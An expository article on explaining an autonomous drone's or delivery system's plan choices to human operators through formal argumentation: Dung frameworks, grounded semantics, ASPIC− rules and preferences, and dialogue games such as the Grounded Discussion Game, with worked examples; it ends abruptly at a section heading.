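# Explaining an Autonomous Agent's Choice of Plan Through Argument Dialogues in Natural Language

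## Why an agent's plan choice needs explaining, and what arguments are

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that carries out tasks without continuous human guidance. Many agents follow a plan, and they have to choose when the plan allows more than one way forward. An argument dialogue is one way to explain that choice to the person who works with the agent. The agent gives its reasons as an argument, the person objects or asks what supports a reason, and the agent replies in ordinary English. This continues until the person runs out of objections or finds a mistake. The method draws on automated planning, natural language generation (the automatic production of text from data or formulas) and formal argumentation, a branch of logic for determining which arguments a reasoner should accept when some conflict.

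### The drone case

*Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the method on a scenario with a drone. The drone has to photograph an area and then land, normally at its base. If it can't reach the base safely, it selects an airfield instead. A human operator watches the flight. At one level of autonomy, the drone shows the operator its next action and waits for confirmation. At another, it goes ahead unless the operator steps in.

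The drone finishes taking photographs and tells its operator that it will fly to airfield B. The operator expected it to return to base and asks why it rejected that option. The drone answers that a system malfunction requires an immediate landing. The operator then asks about airfield A, and the drone answers that low visibility there rules out a visual landing. When the operator asks about an automated landing at A, the drone replies that this is also impossible because it has detected no instrument landing system there.

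All three answers give reasons against something, and none gives a reason for choosing airfield B. The operator has to infer that B is the only option left and that the drone can land there. An operator who doubted either point would have to ask more questions.

### Plans, choice points and questions

A plan is a set of actions and the order in which they may happen. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which hold once it is over. In the drone's plan, it takes off, flies to the target area, takes photographs, flies to one of three landing sites, and lands. Just before the flight to a landing site, the plan has a choice point, a place where the agent must pick one of several actions. Plans in the demonstration could also contain parallel branches, loops for repeated work, and joins where separate branches meet again. Caminada and colleagues assumed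 that somebody had already drawn up the plan, and they concentrated on carrying it out.

A second demonstration from the same group uses a van instead of a drone. *SAsSy* (Tintarev and Kutlak, 2014) follows a driver who takes a package from Edinburgh to Inverness and back, with a choice of roads at each stop. The driver can ask what to do next, why the system does not recommend a certain road, and why it treats a certain statement as true. When the driver asks why the route does not go straight to Perth, the system replies that the road through Stirling is faster because traffic on the other road is very slow. If the driver asks about the traffic, the system cites an accident on the bridge.

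If the driver knows that the police have cleared the accident, the driver can delete the accident from the system's knowledge, and the system goes back to its default, the direct road to Perth. In another exchange, the system rules out a bridge with a 10-ton limit because it has recorded the van's weight as 15 tons, and the driver corrects the weight to 5. The driver could also overrule the system and take the road anyway. Tintarev and Kutlak point out that correcting the knowledge is more useful when a similar job is likely to come up again, since the driver would otherwise have to overrule the system every time.

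A user at a choice point can therefore ask three questions: why the agent chose this action, why it didn't choose another, and what would happen if one of the facts were wrong. An action may be in the plan only because it brings about a precondition of a later action, and a user who keeps asking why can follow such links down to plain facts in the agent's knowledge base.

### Reasons for explaining

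Caminada and colleagues argue that a program's plan is often better than one a person could make, but can take account only of the information the program has. The operator may know that the fog over airfield A has lifted, but not whether the drone has that information. The knowledge base is too large to read through to find out. Asking questions about the plan narrows the search to the facts on which the plan depends. When the operator corrects a false fact or adds a missing one, the system can plan again.

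The group also reasoned that when people and machines each carry out some of a plan's steps, people are more likely to do their part if they trust the plan, and an explanation should help them trust it. Tintarev and Kutlak add that users who do not understand a system may expect too much of it or trust it too little, which can be inefficient or even dangerous. They also want users to be able to spot an unwanted action before it happens.

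The argument from missing information seems the stronger of the two, because it requires only that the operator sometimes knows something the drone does not. But the drone's answers can include only what is already in its knowledge base. If airfield B closed an hour ago and the drone has no record of this, its answers won't mention the closure, and the operator has to notice the gap unaided. The argument from trust depends on how people react to explanations, which the group had not yet tested for these dialogues. More trust is also not a gain in itself if it rises for bad plans as much as for good ones. Tintarev and Kutlak seem aware of this. They note that evaluations of older expert systems (programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules) often measured whether explanations made users accept the system or its decisions. They list two other aims alongside acceptance: transparency,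 which lets users see how the system reached a decision, and scrutability, which lets them tell the system that it is wrong.

### The Aberdeen project

Both demonstrations came out of Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy), a project funded by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). It ran from September 2012 to January 2016, according to the University of Aberdeen's project record. Tintarev, Kutlak and colleagues (2013), in *SAsSy*, named four things a scrutable autonomous system needs: a suitable way to represent plans, a form of reasoning that people can follow, language generation, and ways of presenting information without overwhelming users. The project originally intended agents to argue with one another while drawing up a joint plan, and the system to retell that argument to the user. In the project record's example, one agent proposes an action because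 it is cheap, a second objects that it does not address safety concerns, and the agents settle on another. The 2014 demonstrations with the drone and the van were narrower, using ready-made plans and arguments about which branch to take. In 2020 three members of the team summarized the work in a book chapter.

### Arguments and the graph they form

An argument, in this field, is a chain of rules that leads from facts or defaults to a conclusion. Take the drone at its choice point, and suppose it can build these three:

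- *Base*: the photographs are complete, and after a mission the drone normally lands at its base, so it should fly to the base.
- *Fault*: a warning light reports a malfunction, and a malfunction requires an immediate landing, so the drone should not fly to the base.
- *Sensor*: the sensor behind the warning light has failed its own self-test, so the warning is no evidence of a malfunction.

The first two follow the Aberdeen scenario; the third is added for illustration. *Base* and *Fault* have contradictory conclusions. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and a new fact can never remove an old conclusion. Tintarev and Kutlak chose argumentation because it can reason with contradictory statements and allows new information to overturn earlier conclusions.

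The standard theory comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which aimed to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Its central step is to ignore what is inside an argument. An argumentation framework is a pair (*Ar*, *def*), where *Ar* is a set of arguments and *def* is a set of ordered pairs recording which argument defeats which. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are defeats. Dung calls the arrows "attacks", but the two terms differ once an agent has preferences. An attack is then any conflict between two arguments, and a defeat is an attack that still succeeds after the preferences are taken into account. *Base* and *Fault* attack each other, but only *Fault* defeats the other, because the drone ranks the rule about malfunctions above its habit of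 going home. The example has the arguments {*Base*, *Fault*, *Sensor*} and the defeats {(*Fault*, *Base*), (*Sensor*, *Fault*)}, which form a chain.

Dung's definitions then say which sets of arguments hold together. Let *S* be any set of arguments in the graph.

- *S* is conflict-free if no member of *S* defeats a member of *S*.
- *S* defends an argument *X* if, for every argument *Y* that defeats *X*, some member of *S* defeats *Y*.
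- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set {*Base*} is conflict-free but not admissible, because *Fault* defeats *Base* and nothing in the set defeats *Fault*. Adding *Sensor*, which defeats *Fault*, makes the set admissible. The set {*Sensor*} is also admissible.

### Working out what to accept

A semantics, in argumentation theory, is a rule that says which sets of arguments a reasoner may accept together. Each set that passes is an extension. The most cautious of the standard choices is the grounded semantics, which accepts only what can be built up from arguments that nothing defeats. Write *F*(*S*) for the set of all arguments that *S* defends. In a finite graph the grounded extension is what results from starting with the empty set ∅ and applying *F* until nothing changes. For the chain:

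1. *F*(∅) = {*Sensor*}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no defeaters, and *Sensor* is the only one.
2. *F*({*Sensor*}) = {*Sensor*, *Base*}. The one defeater of *Base* is *Fault*, and *Sensor* defeats *Fault*.
3. *F*({*Sensor*, *Base*}) = {*Sensor*, *Base*}. Nothing new comes in, so the process stops.

The grounded extension is {*Sensor*, *Base*}, so the drone should fly home. Without *Sensor*, nothing defeats *Fault* and nothing defends *Base*. The same procedure then gives {*Fault*}, and the drone must land elsewhere. Removing one fact about a sensor reverses the decision, even though both arguments about where to fly stay the same.

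Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, presents the same theory through labels, which many readers will find easier. A labelling gives every argument one of the labels "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided", under these rules:

- an argument is in if and only if all its defeaters are out;
- an argument is out if and only if at least one of its defeaters is in;
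- any other argument is undecided.

In the chain, *Sensor* has no defeaters, so under the first rule it must be in and cannot be undecided. That puts *Fault* out, which puts *Base* in. No other labelling obeys the rules.

The grounded extension can be empty, however, when two arguments defeat each other. Suppose the drone has ruled out its base and both airfields are usable. *Near* supports airfield A because it is closer, and *Long* supports airfield B because its runway is longer. The drone ranks neither consideration above the other, so each argument defeats the other. Since both arguments have a defeater, the empty set defends neither, and the computation stops at the first step with *F*(∅) = ∅.

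The labelling rules allow three labellings here: *Near* in and *Long* out, the reverse, or both undecided. Caminada reads every such labelling as a reasonable position to take. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling with the fewest arguments in and the most undecided, which here is the one with both undecided. A drone that relied on the grounded extension alone would have no accepted argument for either airfield, so it would need a preference between distance and runway length before it could choose an airfield and explain its choice.

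Under the preferred semantics, an extension is any admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set, so here there are two, {*Near*} and {*Long*}. The grounded semantics is better for explaining a choice already made, because it always yields exactly one extension and so one verdict to explain. Under the preferred semantics, the rejected airfield may have a defence as good as the chosen one's.

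### From a list to a dialogue

The agent could show the user the grounded extension it has computed, which for the chain is {*Sensor*, *Base*}. This list is correct, but it omits *Fault*, the objection an operator would raise on seeing the warning light. It also doesn't show that *Base* depends on *Sensor*. With a real knowledge base, the list would be far longer, and most of its arguments would be unrelated to the landing.

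*Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* (Caminada, 2017) proposes a discussion instead. If a doctor asks why a system recommends a certain medicine, the doctor should be able to object that the patient is diabetic and that the drug could have side effects in such a case. The system should be able to reply that recent studies found those effects to be relatively minor. This exchange should replace the answer that the argument belongs to "the minimal fixpoint of monotonic function F", which is the formal definition of the grounded extension. The drone's chain of arguments can be presented in the same way. The agent claims that it should fly to the base, the operator points to the malfunction warning, and the agent replies that the sensor has failed its self-test. The explanation now includes *Fault* and the argument that defeats it, and the operator's objections determine how much of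 the graph the agent presents.

Caminada requires the rules of the discussion to match the semantics exactly, so that the agent can be sure of winning if and only if the semantics accepts its argument. This is necessary because a system could reply quickly to every objection even when its plan is bad. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* gives one such set of rules for the grounded extension, so that users can learn why a system gave its advice and test whether it can meet their own objections.

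## Turning a domain's rules into arguments about actions

*Base*, *Fault* and *Sensor* were ready-made arguments, but a drone has to build its own from what it knows. Members of the Aberdeen team developed a rule system, ASPIC−, that lets it do this. *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut* (Caminada, Modgil and Oren, 2014) defines ASPIC− as a simplified variant of an existing framework, ASPIC+. The definitions in ASPIC− determine which arguments the drone can build, which of them attack each other, and which attacks count as defeats. The drone can then compute a grounded extension.

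### Rules and nested arguments

A strict rule, written with →, holds without exception. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, holds unless other information overrides it. *Demo* (Tintarev and Kutlak, 2014) gives an example of each for a delivery van. The rule that a flooded road is closed is strict. The rule that a snow-covered road is closed is defeasible, because a plough may have cleared the road. A rule with no premises is a fact if it is strict and an assumption if it is defeasible.

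The table lists the rules for the drone at its choice point. The scenario is modelled on the 2014 demonstration, but the rules and their strengths are illustrative. The sign ¬ means "not", and a higher number means a stronger rule.

| Argument | Top rule | Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-visibility* | → lowVisA | fact | Visibility at airfield A is low. |
| *No-ILS* | → noILSA | fact | There is no instrument landing system at A. |
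| *Malfunction* | → malfunction | fact | The drone has a malfunction. |
| *Fly-B* | ⇒ flyB | 1 | By default, fly to airfield B. |
| *A-usable* | ⇒ usableA | 2 | Airfield A is normally usable. |
| *A-not-B* | usableA ⇒ ¬flyB | 2 | If A is usable, normally don't fly to B. |
| *Fly-A* | usableA ⇒ flyA | 2 | If A is usable, normally fly to A. |
| *A-unusable* | lowVisA, noILSA ⇒ ¬usableA | 3 | With low visibility and no instrument landing, A is normally unusable. |
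| *Base-reachable* | ⇒ reachBase | 2 | The drone can normally reach its base. |
| *Base-not-B* | reachBase ⇒ ¬flyB | 2 | If it can reach the base, normally don't fly to B. |
| *Fly-base* | reachBase ⇒ flyBase | 2 | If it can reach the base, normally fly there. |
| *Base-unreachable* | malfunction ⇒ ¬reachBase | 3 | With a malfunction, it normally can't reach the base. |

An argument consists of a rule and, for each premise of that rule, an argument whose conclusion is that premise. *Fly-A* applies the rule usableA ⇒ flyA and uses *A-usable* as its argument for usableA, so its full form is (⇒ usableA) ⇒ flyA. The last rule applied is the argument's top rule. An argument's sub-arguments are the argument itself and all the arguments nested inside it, so *A-unusable* has three: *Low-visibility*, *No-ILS* and *A-unusable*. An argument is strict if it uses no defeasible rule anywhere, and defeasible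 otherwise. Here, the three facts are strict arguments and the other nine arguments are defeasible.

### Rebutting and undercutting

One argument rebuts another if its conclusion contradicts the conclusion of the other argument or of one of the other's sub-arguments. *A-unusable* rebuts *A-usable* because their conclusions contradict each other. It also rebuts *Fly-A* and *A-not-B*, because both contain *A-usable* as a sub-argument.

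An undercutting argument is a reason to think that the evidence, even if true, does not support the conclusion in this case. To make such arguments possible, a defeasible rule can be given a name, so that the conclusion of an undercutting argument can be that the named rule does not apply. *Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, we can normally conclude that it is red, but not if a red light is shining on it. The red light does not show that the object has some other colour. Similarly, *Sensor*, the argument about the failed self-test, is a reason to ignore the warning light but not a reason to think that the drone is in good order.

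### Attacking the conclusion of a strict rule

ASPIC− and ASPIC+ differ over what a rebuttal may target. In Caminada and colleagues' demonstration, the drone's knowledge base included a strict rule that low visibility at airfield A makes a visual landing there impossible. Suppose the drone only assumes low visibility, based on a forecast, and applies this rule. The operator has just heard a pilot report a visual landing at A, and so argues that one is possible.

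Unrestricted rebut, which ASPIC− uses, allows an attack on any conclusion reached using a defeasible rule, on the idea that a conclusion is open to doubt if any step towards it was. The drone started from an assumption, so the operator's argument attacks the drone's. Restricted rebut, which ASPIC+ uses, allows the attack only if the last rule used to reach the conclusion is defeasible. The drone's last step was strict, so the operator has to attack the assumption by arguing that visibility at A isn't low. Caminada traces the restricted form to classical logic, where anyone who disputes a valid derivation must dispute its premises.

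The operator loses little under restricted rebut, because there is only one assumption to deny. Caminada, Modgil and Oren's case against it depends on there being at least two. In their example, John says that Bob will attend two conferences this year, because both have accepted his papers. Mary objects that Bob's budget of £1,000 covers only one foreign trip. John has two defeasible conclusions, one for each conference, and joins them with a strict rule of logic into "Bob will attend both". Mary wants to deny this joint statement, but restricted rebut does not let her attack it. She must instead argue that Bob will attend one particular conference and so can't attend the other, even though she has no idea which he will choose.

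Caminada, Modgil and Oren call this unnatural in a dialogue, where speakers are answerable for what they assert. They find restricted rebut acceptable in ASPIC+, which computes an outcome from one body of rules and has no separate speakers. Their objection applies to the Aberdeen system, because an operator who questions a drone is a separate speaker. But it rests on a single invented conversation, and the paper on the drone claimed only that unrestricted rebut "should be more natural for humans". *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program built on ASPIC−, cites a 2018 empirical study that found the unrestricted form closer to how people evaluate arguments.

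### What the freer attacks cost

Unrestricted rebut can let an agent accept conclusions that cannot be true together. Modgil and Prakken show this with a man who wears a ring, which normally means he is married, and is a party animal, which normally means he is a bachelor. Two strict rules add that a married man is not a bachelor and that a bachelor is not married. Because "married" and "bachelor" are different words, the two arguments contradict each other only after a strict rule extends the first to "not a bachelor" and the second to "not married".

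With unrestricted rebut and equally strong rules, the argument for "married" can defend itself by attacking the argument for "not married", and the argument for "bachelor" can do the same against "not a bachelor". Under the preferred semantics, the agent may therefore accept both arguments and conclude that the man is a married bachelor. Under the grounded semantics, it accepts only the claims about the ring and the parties, because all four arguments about the man's marital status have defeaters.

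Caminada, Modgil and Oren proved that, under certain conditions, the conclusions ASPIC− accepts never contradict each other and include everything that follows from them by strict rules. The agent must use the grounded semantics, and a single scale must rank all the defeasible rules, with ties allowed. The strict rules must be consistent, and each must come with its transpositions, which reason from the denial of the rule's conclusion to the denial of a premise. For example, the rule "if visibility is low, a visual landing is impossible" has the transposition "if a visual landing is possible, visibility is not low".

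*Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) still describes these conditions as limitations. According to the paper, no existing ASPIC-style system was known to combine preferences, undercuts and freer rebuttals and meet all the standard requirements under a semantics like the preferred one. The restriction to the grounded semantics matters little for the drone, since it needs a single verdict anyway.

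### From attacks to defeats

A rebuttal counts as a defeat unless the attacking argument is weaker than the sub-argument it contradicts. An undercut counts as a defeat regardless of strength. Strict arguments are stronger than all defeasible ones, so assumptions cannot overturn facts.

Comparing two arguments is simple when each has only one defeasible rule. For longer arguments, the designer has to choose which rules to count. The weakest-link principle counts every defeasible rule in an argument, while the last-link principle counts only the last defeasible rule on the way to the conclusion (or several, if a strict rule then joins them). The designer must also choose how to compare the resulting sets:

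- Under the elitist ordering, a set is weaker if it contains a rule weaker than every rule in the other set.
- Under the democratic ordering, a set is weaker if each of its rules is weaker than some rule in the other set.

When the strengths are numbers, the elitist ordering compares the lowest number in each set, and the democratic ordering compares the highest.

Modgil and Prakken illustrate the choice between last link and weakest link with two cases that have the same form. In a university library, snoring normally counts as misbehaviour, and people who misbehave normally lose access. Professors normally keep it. In the other case, people born in Scotland are normally Scottish, and Scottish people normally like whisky, but fitness lovers normally don't. Give the first rule in each chain strength 1, the second rule strength 3, and the opposing rule strength 2. The chain then fares as follows:

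| | Elitist | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1 against 2: the chain loses | 3 against 2: the chain wins |
| Last link | 3 against 2: the chain wins | 3 against 2: the chain wins |

Modgil and Prakken, who use the elitist ordering here, report an argument that last link suits legal and other normative rules. The library dispute is between two rules about access, so how strongly snoring indicates misbehaviour doesn't affect it. Under last link, the snoring professor loses access. Weakest link seems better to them for factual questions, because doubt about whether a person born in Scotland is Scottish should carry over to whether that person likes whisky. The drone's choice involves both a factual question, whether it can reach its base, and a policy question, where it should land.

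Despite its name, "weakest link" lets the strongest rule decide when combined with the democratic ordering, so the doubtful first step in the whisky case makes no difference. Bowers and colleagues use this combination in their program. *An Implementation of Argument-Based Discussion using aspic-*, by Caminada and Uebis, describes an earlier program that lets the user select one of the four combinations when starting it.

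### Arguments of equal strength

The project's publications differ in how they treat ties. Under the 2014 definition, an attacker defeats its target if it is no weaker, so two equally strong arguments that rebut each other also defeat each other. Unless something else resolves the conflict, the grounded semantics leaves both undecided, as it did with *Near* and *Long*.

The team's 2020 book chapter has a stricter definition, under which every rule in the attacker must be stronger than every rule in the target. The chapter's explanation of this definition is looser and requires only one of the attacker's rules to outrank all of the target's. In either version, equally strong arguments do not defeat each other. If nothing else defeats them, the drone accepts both arguments and their contradictory conclusions.

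Under the 2014 definition, no conflict-free set contains two arguments with contradictory conclusions, because at least one of them is not weaker than the other and therefore defeats it. This is the main step in Caminada, Modgil and Oren's proof that accepted conclusions never directly contradict each other, and it is a good reason to prefer their definition.

As printed, their definition compares the attacker with the whole target argument, although one of their proofs uses only the sub-argument under attack. Caminada's 2017 version makes the sub-argument explicit. Suppose the rule usableA ⇒ flyA had strength 4 and the drone used weakest link with the democratic ordering. *A-unusable*, at strength 3, would defeat *A-usable*. Under the printed definition, however, it would not defeat *Fly-A*, because it would be weaker than *Fly-A* as a whole. The drone would then reject the claim that airfield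 A is usable but still accept that it should fly there.

### The drone's decision

The drone's rules produce three disputes, over whether to fly to B, whether A is usable, and whether the drone can reach its base. These disputes give 12 attacks, all rebuttals. Since the only strict rules are facts, restricted rebut would give the same 12. Within each argument, the defeasible rules all have the same strength, so all four ways of comparing arguments agree.

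| Attacker | Target | Strengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fly-B* | *A-not-B*, *Base-not-B* | 1 against 2 | 2 attacks fail |
| *A-not-B*, *Base-not-B* | *Fly-B* | 2 against 1 | 2 defeats |
| *A-usable* | *A-unusable* | 2 against 3 | 1 attack fails |
| *A-unusable* | *A-usable*, *A-not-B*, *Fly-A* | 3 against 2 | 3 defeats |
| *Base-reachable* | *Base-unreachable* | 2 against 3 | 1 attack fails |
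| *Base-unreachable* | *Base-reachable*, *Base-not-B*, *Fly-base* | 3 against 2 | 3 defeats |

Suppose first that the drone ignores the strengths, so that all 12 attacks are defeats. Nothing defeats the three facts, so the grounded extension starts with them. Each of the other nine arguments has a defeater, and the facts can't defend any of them because they defeat nothing. The drone therefore accepts only that visibility is low, that there is no instrument landing system at A and that it has a malfunction. It accepts no argument about where to fly.

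With the strengths, only eight defeats remain, and the computation gets further:

1. Nothing defeats the three facts, *A-unusable* or *Base-unreachable*, so all five are in.
2. *A-unusable* puts *A-usable*, *A-not-B* and *Fly-A* out. *Base-unreachable* puts *Base-reachable*, *Base-not-B* and *Fly-base* out.
3. *Fly-B* had two defeaters, *A-not-B* and *Base-not-B*. Both are now out, so *Fly-B* is in.

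Six arguments are in and six are out, and the drone flies to airfield B. *Fly-B* is the weakest argument and loses to both arguments that directly oppose it, but it is still in because stronger arguments defeat those opponents. Its strength of 1 makes airfield B a fallback for when the drone has ruled out the alternatives. An operator who asks about the decision can follow these defeats one at a time in a dialogue.

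The rules also give sensible results when the operator corrects a single fact. If the operator deletes the malfunction, the drone can no longer build the argument *Base-unreachable*, so *Fly-base* is accepted and *Fly-B* is rejected. If the malfunction stays but visibility at A improves, the drone flies to A.

### What the author of the rules must supply

Someone has to write all of this down, and mistakes are easy to miss. If visibility improves and the malfunction clears, for example, *Fly-A* and *Fly-base* are both in, so the drone has accepted arguments for flying to two places at once. A drone can't do that, but no rule in the table excludes it, so the two arguments don't attack each other.

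The author could repair this by adding the rule reachBase ⇒ ¬flyA, but the rule needs a strength. At strength 2, the new argument ties with *Fly-A*, and both remain undecided. At strength 3, it wins under last link and under weakest link with the democratic ordering. Under weakest link with the elitist ordering, the two still tie because the weakest rule in each has strength 2. The same strength can therefore give different results depending on a setting the operator may never have seen. The table also has no premise about conditions at airfield B, so the drone would fly there even if its knowledge base contained a report that B was closed, unless somebody had written a rule connecting that report to the choice of airfield.

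Software can do some of this work. In the program by Bowers and colleagues, a user describes a rule in plain English and a language model proposes a formal version, including the rule's strength. The program rejects malformed proposals, a second model call flags possible mistakes, and the rule takes effect only after the user approves it. The same request can produce different formal versions on different runs. Whoever approves a rule for the drone still has to judge whether it is true of real airfields and whether it should outrank the other rules. Because the strengths are numbers rather than arguments, they are also hard to explain to a user who asks why one reason outweighs another.

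ASPIC− has no built-in notion of time either, so a fact is either in the knowledge base or not. The three facts about the drone don't include when the malfunction began, how soon the drone has to land, or whether visibility at A will improve before it arrives. An author could define separate statements for visibility at two o'clock and at three o'clock, but would also have to write rules connecting them. The plan contains the order of actions, and the rules only help the drone choose at one point in it. However, other researchers have encoded planning itself in a related system called assumption-based argumentation.

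## Dialogue games that prove an argument is accepted

The drone can now work out that it should fly to airfield B, but the operator has not seen the reasoning. A proof dialogue presents the reasoning as a game between two players about one argument in the graph, called the main argument. The proponent, here the drone, defends the main argument, and the opponent, here the operator, doubts it.

### What a proof dialogue has to deliver

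A discussion game matches the semantics exactly if it is both sound and complete. It is sound if the proponent can win only when the main argument is accepted under the semantics, and complete if the proponent can win whenever that argument is accepted. In the weak form of completeness, at least one possible course of the game ends in a win for the proponent, perhaps only because the opponent made a helpful move. In the strong form, the proponent has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the opponent does. A drone needs the strong form because it can't choose the operator's objections.

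Caminada adds that winning one game should be enough to prove that an argument is accepted. In everyday life, people try to persuade each other in a single conversation, and by the end the listener should have heard enough to accept the claim.

Caminada also wants the game to be short and to resemble ordinary discussion. The number of moves should grow only in proportion to the number of arguments the players have to settle. Neither player should have to raise an objection and then argue against it, and the opponent should be able to say "fair enough" when a reply succeeds.

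Three games for the grounded semantics meet these demands to different degrees. Caminada compares them on a graph of eight abstract arguments:

| Argument | Defeaters | Grounded label |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | in |
| B | A | out |
| C | B | in |
| D | C, G | out |
| E | B, D | in |
| F | A, B | out |
| G | H | undecided |
| H | G | undecided |

G and H stay undecided because they defeat each other and nothing breaks the tie.

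### The Standard Grounded Game

The oldest of the three games dates from work by Prakken and Sartor in 1997. The players take turns putting forward an argument, which is the only kind of move. The proponent starts with the main argument, and every later argument must defeat the one just before it. The proponent may not repeat an argument, which prevents endless games when arguments defeat each other. A player who cannot move loses.

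To defend C, the proponent plays C, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent answers with A. Nothing defeats A, so the proponent wins. If the main argument is G, the opponent answers with H. Only G defeats H, and the proponent may not repeat G, so the opponent wins. Both results agree with the labels in the table.

A single game can give the wrong result for F, which is out. If the proponent plays F and the opponent answers with B, the proponent wins with A, although the opponent could have won at once by playing A against F. A single win therefore doesn't prove that an argument is in, because all its defeaters must be out and one game follows up only one defeater of each argument the proponent plays. Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* (2012), object that showing that one defeater is out can hardly persuade anybody that all of them are.

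The proof must be a whole winning strategy, in the form of a tree with the main argument at the root. Each of the proponent's arguments has all its defeaters directly below it, each of the opponent's arguments has one reply below it, and every branch must end in a win for the proponent. The tree for E has two branches: E, B, A and E, D, C, B, A. Such a tree exists for an argument if and only if the argument is in the grounded extension.

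The tree for E repeats A and B, and in other graphs the repetition grows exponentially. Caminada describes an example by Podlaszewski in which two objections attack the main argument and each has one reply. Both replies face the same two further objections, each of which again has one reply, and so on, until a single undefeated argument answers the last two objections. The tree repeats the shared objections under each reply, so the number of branches doubles with every new pair of objections. If there are *n* pairs of arguments between the main argument and the final one, where *n* is odd, the graph has 2*n* + 2 arguments and the tree has 2^((*n*+1)/2) branches. The table compares these sizes with the length of the same proof in Caminada's later Grounded Discussion Game.

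| Arguments in the graph | Branches in the tree | Moves in the tree | Moves in the Grounded Discussion Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| 12 | 8 | 29 | 24 |
| 24 | 64 | 253 | 48 |
| 44 | 2,048 | 8,189 | 88 |

For small graphs, the tree is no longer than the alternative, but with 44 arguments it would be too long for any operator to listen to. The drone would also have to turn the tree into a single sequence of moves, because a conversation can't branch.

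### The Grounded Persuasion Game

Caminada and Podlaszewski designed a game in which one win is enough. They based it on a tradition of formal dialogue that goes back to the work of Hamblin and Mackenzie in the 1970s. It has four moves:

- **claim**: the proponent opens by claiming that the main argument is in.
- **why**: the opponent asks why an argument has the label the proponent gave it.
- **because**: the proponent answers. To explain why an argument is in, the proponent must list all its defeaters as out. To explain why an argument is out, the proponent must name one defeater that is in.
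- **concede**: the opponent agrees with one of the proponent's labels.

Each player has a commitment store, which records the labels that player is committed to so far. A label is an open issue if the proponent has asserted it and the opponent has not yet conceded it. The opponent must always ask about the most recent open issue. Caminada and Podlaszewski assume an opponent who is as sceptical as possible. This opponent concedes a label only when earlier concessions leave no choice, but must then concede it immediately.

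The proponent may not give an open issue as a reason. Without this rule, the proponent could defend G by saying that H is out, defend that by saying that G is in, and continue forever. The game ends when no move is possible, and the proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the main claim.

Suppose the proponent claims that E is in. The opponent asks why, and the proponent answers that B and D are out. The opponent asks about B, and the proponent answers that A is in. Since A has no defeaters, the opponent must concede that A is in and then that B is out. The opponent asks about D, and the proponent answers that C is in. The only defeater of C is B, which the opponent has already conceded is out. The opponent therefore has to concede that C is in, then that D is out, and finally that E is in, so the proponent wins in 12 moves.

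If the opponent asks about D before B, the proponent loses. The proponent again answers that C is in, and the opponent asks why. The only answer is that B is out, but this is still an open issue, because the proponent mentioned B at the start and the opponent has not conceded it. Naming G instead of C as the defeater of D doesn't help, because defending G leads to the circle with H.

The game is sound but only weakly complete, meaning the proponent can win for every argument in the grounded extension if the opponent asks questions in an order that favors the proponent. A drone that had chosen correctly could therefore lose to an operator who asked reasonable questions in an unfavorable order.

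Caminada also criticizes the game for making the proponent list the objections to its own claim. The proponent brought up B and D in the example, and people rarely do this in a discussion except by mistake. This criticism seems weaker when the purpose is to explain a decision, because an operator may want to know which objections the drone considered, including some the operator would never have thought of.

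### The Grounded Discussion Game

Caminada published a replacement in 2015. Its four moves refer to the labellings that obey the three labelling rules. A graph may have several such labellings, and the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that are labelled "in" in all of them.

- **HTB(X)**, "X has to be the case": the proponent claims that X is in under every such labelling.
- **CB(X)**, "X can be the case, or at least cannot be ruled out": the opponent claims that X is in or undecided under at least one such labelling.
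- **CONCEDE(X)**: the opponent agrees that X has to be the case.
- **RETRACT(X)**: the opponent gives up the claim that X can be the case.

The proponent opens with HTB for the main argument. The following rules then apply:

1. The proponent may play HTB(X) only straight after a CB move, and X must defeat the argument in that move.
2. The opponent may play CB(X) only if X defeats the argument in the most recent HTB move that the opponent has not conceded. The opponent may not play two CB moves in a row or raise an argument again after retracting it.
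3. After HTB(X), the opponent can concede X once the opponent has retracted every defeater of X. If X has no defeaters, the opponent can concede it immediately.
4. After CB(X), the opponent can retract X once the opponent has conceded at least one defeater of X.
5. While a concession or retraction is possible, nobody may play HTB or CB.

The discussion also ends if any argument appears a second time in an HTB or CB move. If the same player has used it twice, the discussion is circular. If both players have used it, the proponent's position contradicts itself. The opponent wins in either case because the burden of proof is on the proponent. Otherwise the discussion continues until no move is possible, and the proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the main argument.

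The discussion of C takes six moves: HTB(C), CB(B), HTB(A), CONCEDE(A), RETRACT(B), CONCEDE(C). For G, the proponent plays HTB(G) and the opponent plays CB(H). The proponent can then only repeat HTB(G), which ends the discussion, and the proponent loses.

These rules prevent the undeserved win for F. The proponent plays HTB(F), the opponent plays CB(B), and the proponent plays HTB(A). The opponent concedes A and retracts B. But A also defeats F, so the opponent cannot concede F yet and can only play CB(A). Since the proponent has already used A, the discussion ends and the proponent loses.

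The order of the opponent's objections to E no longer matters either. If the opponent starts with D, the dialogue runs HTB(E), CB(D), HTB(C), CB(B), HTB(A), and the opponent then concedes A, retracts B, concedes C, retracts D and concedes E. Starting with B leads to the same result, also in ten moves. The proponent doesn't have to mention B before the opponent raises it, so B cannot interfere with the defence of C.

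Rule 2 makes the opponent finish one line of discussion before starting another. Caminada justifies this in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* with a graph in which the same objection counts against two of the proponent's replies. Without the rule, the opponent could raise the objection to one reply, switch to another line before the proponent had dealt with the objection, and raise it again there. This would count as a repeat, and the proponent would lose even though the grounded extension contained the main argument.

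### Why a won discussion is a proof

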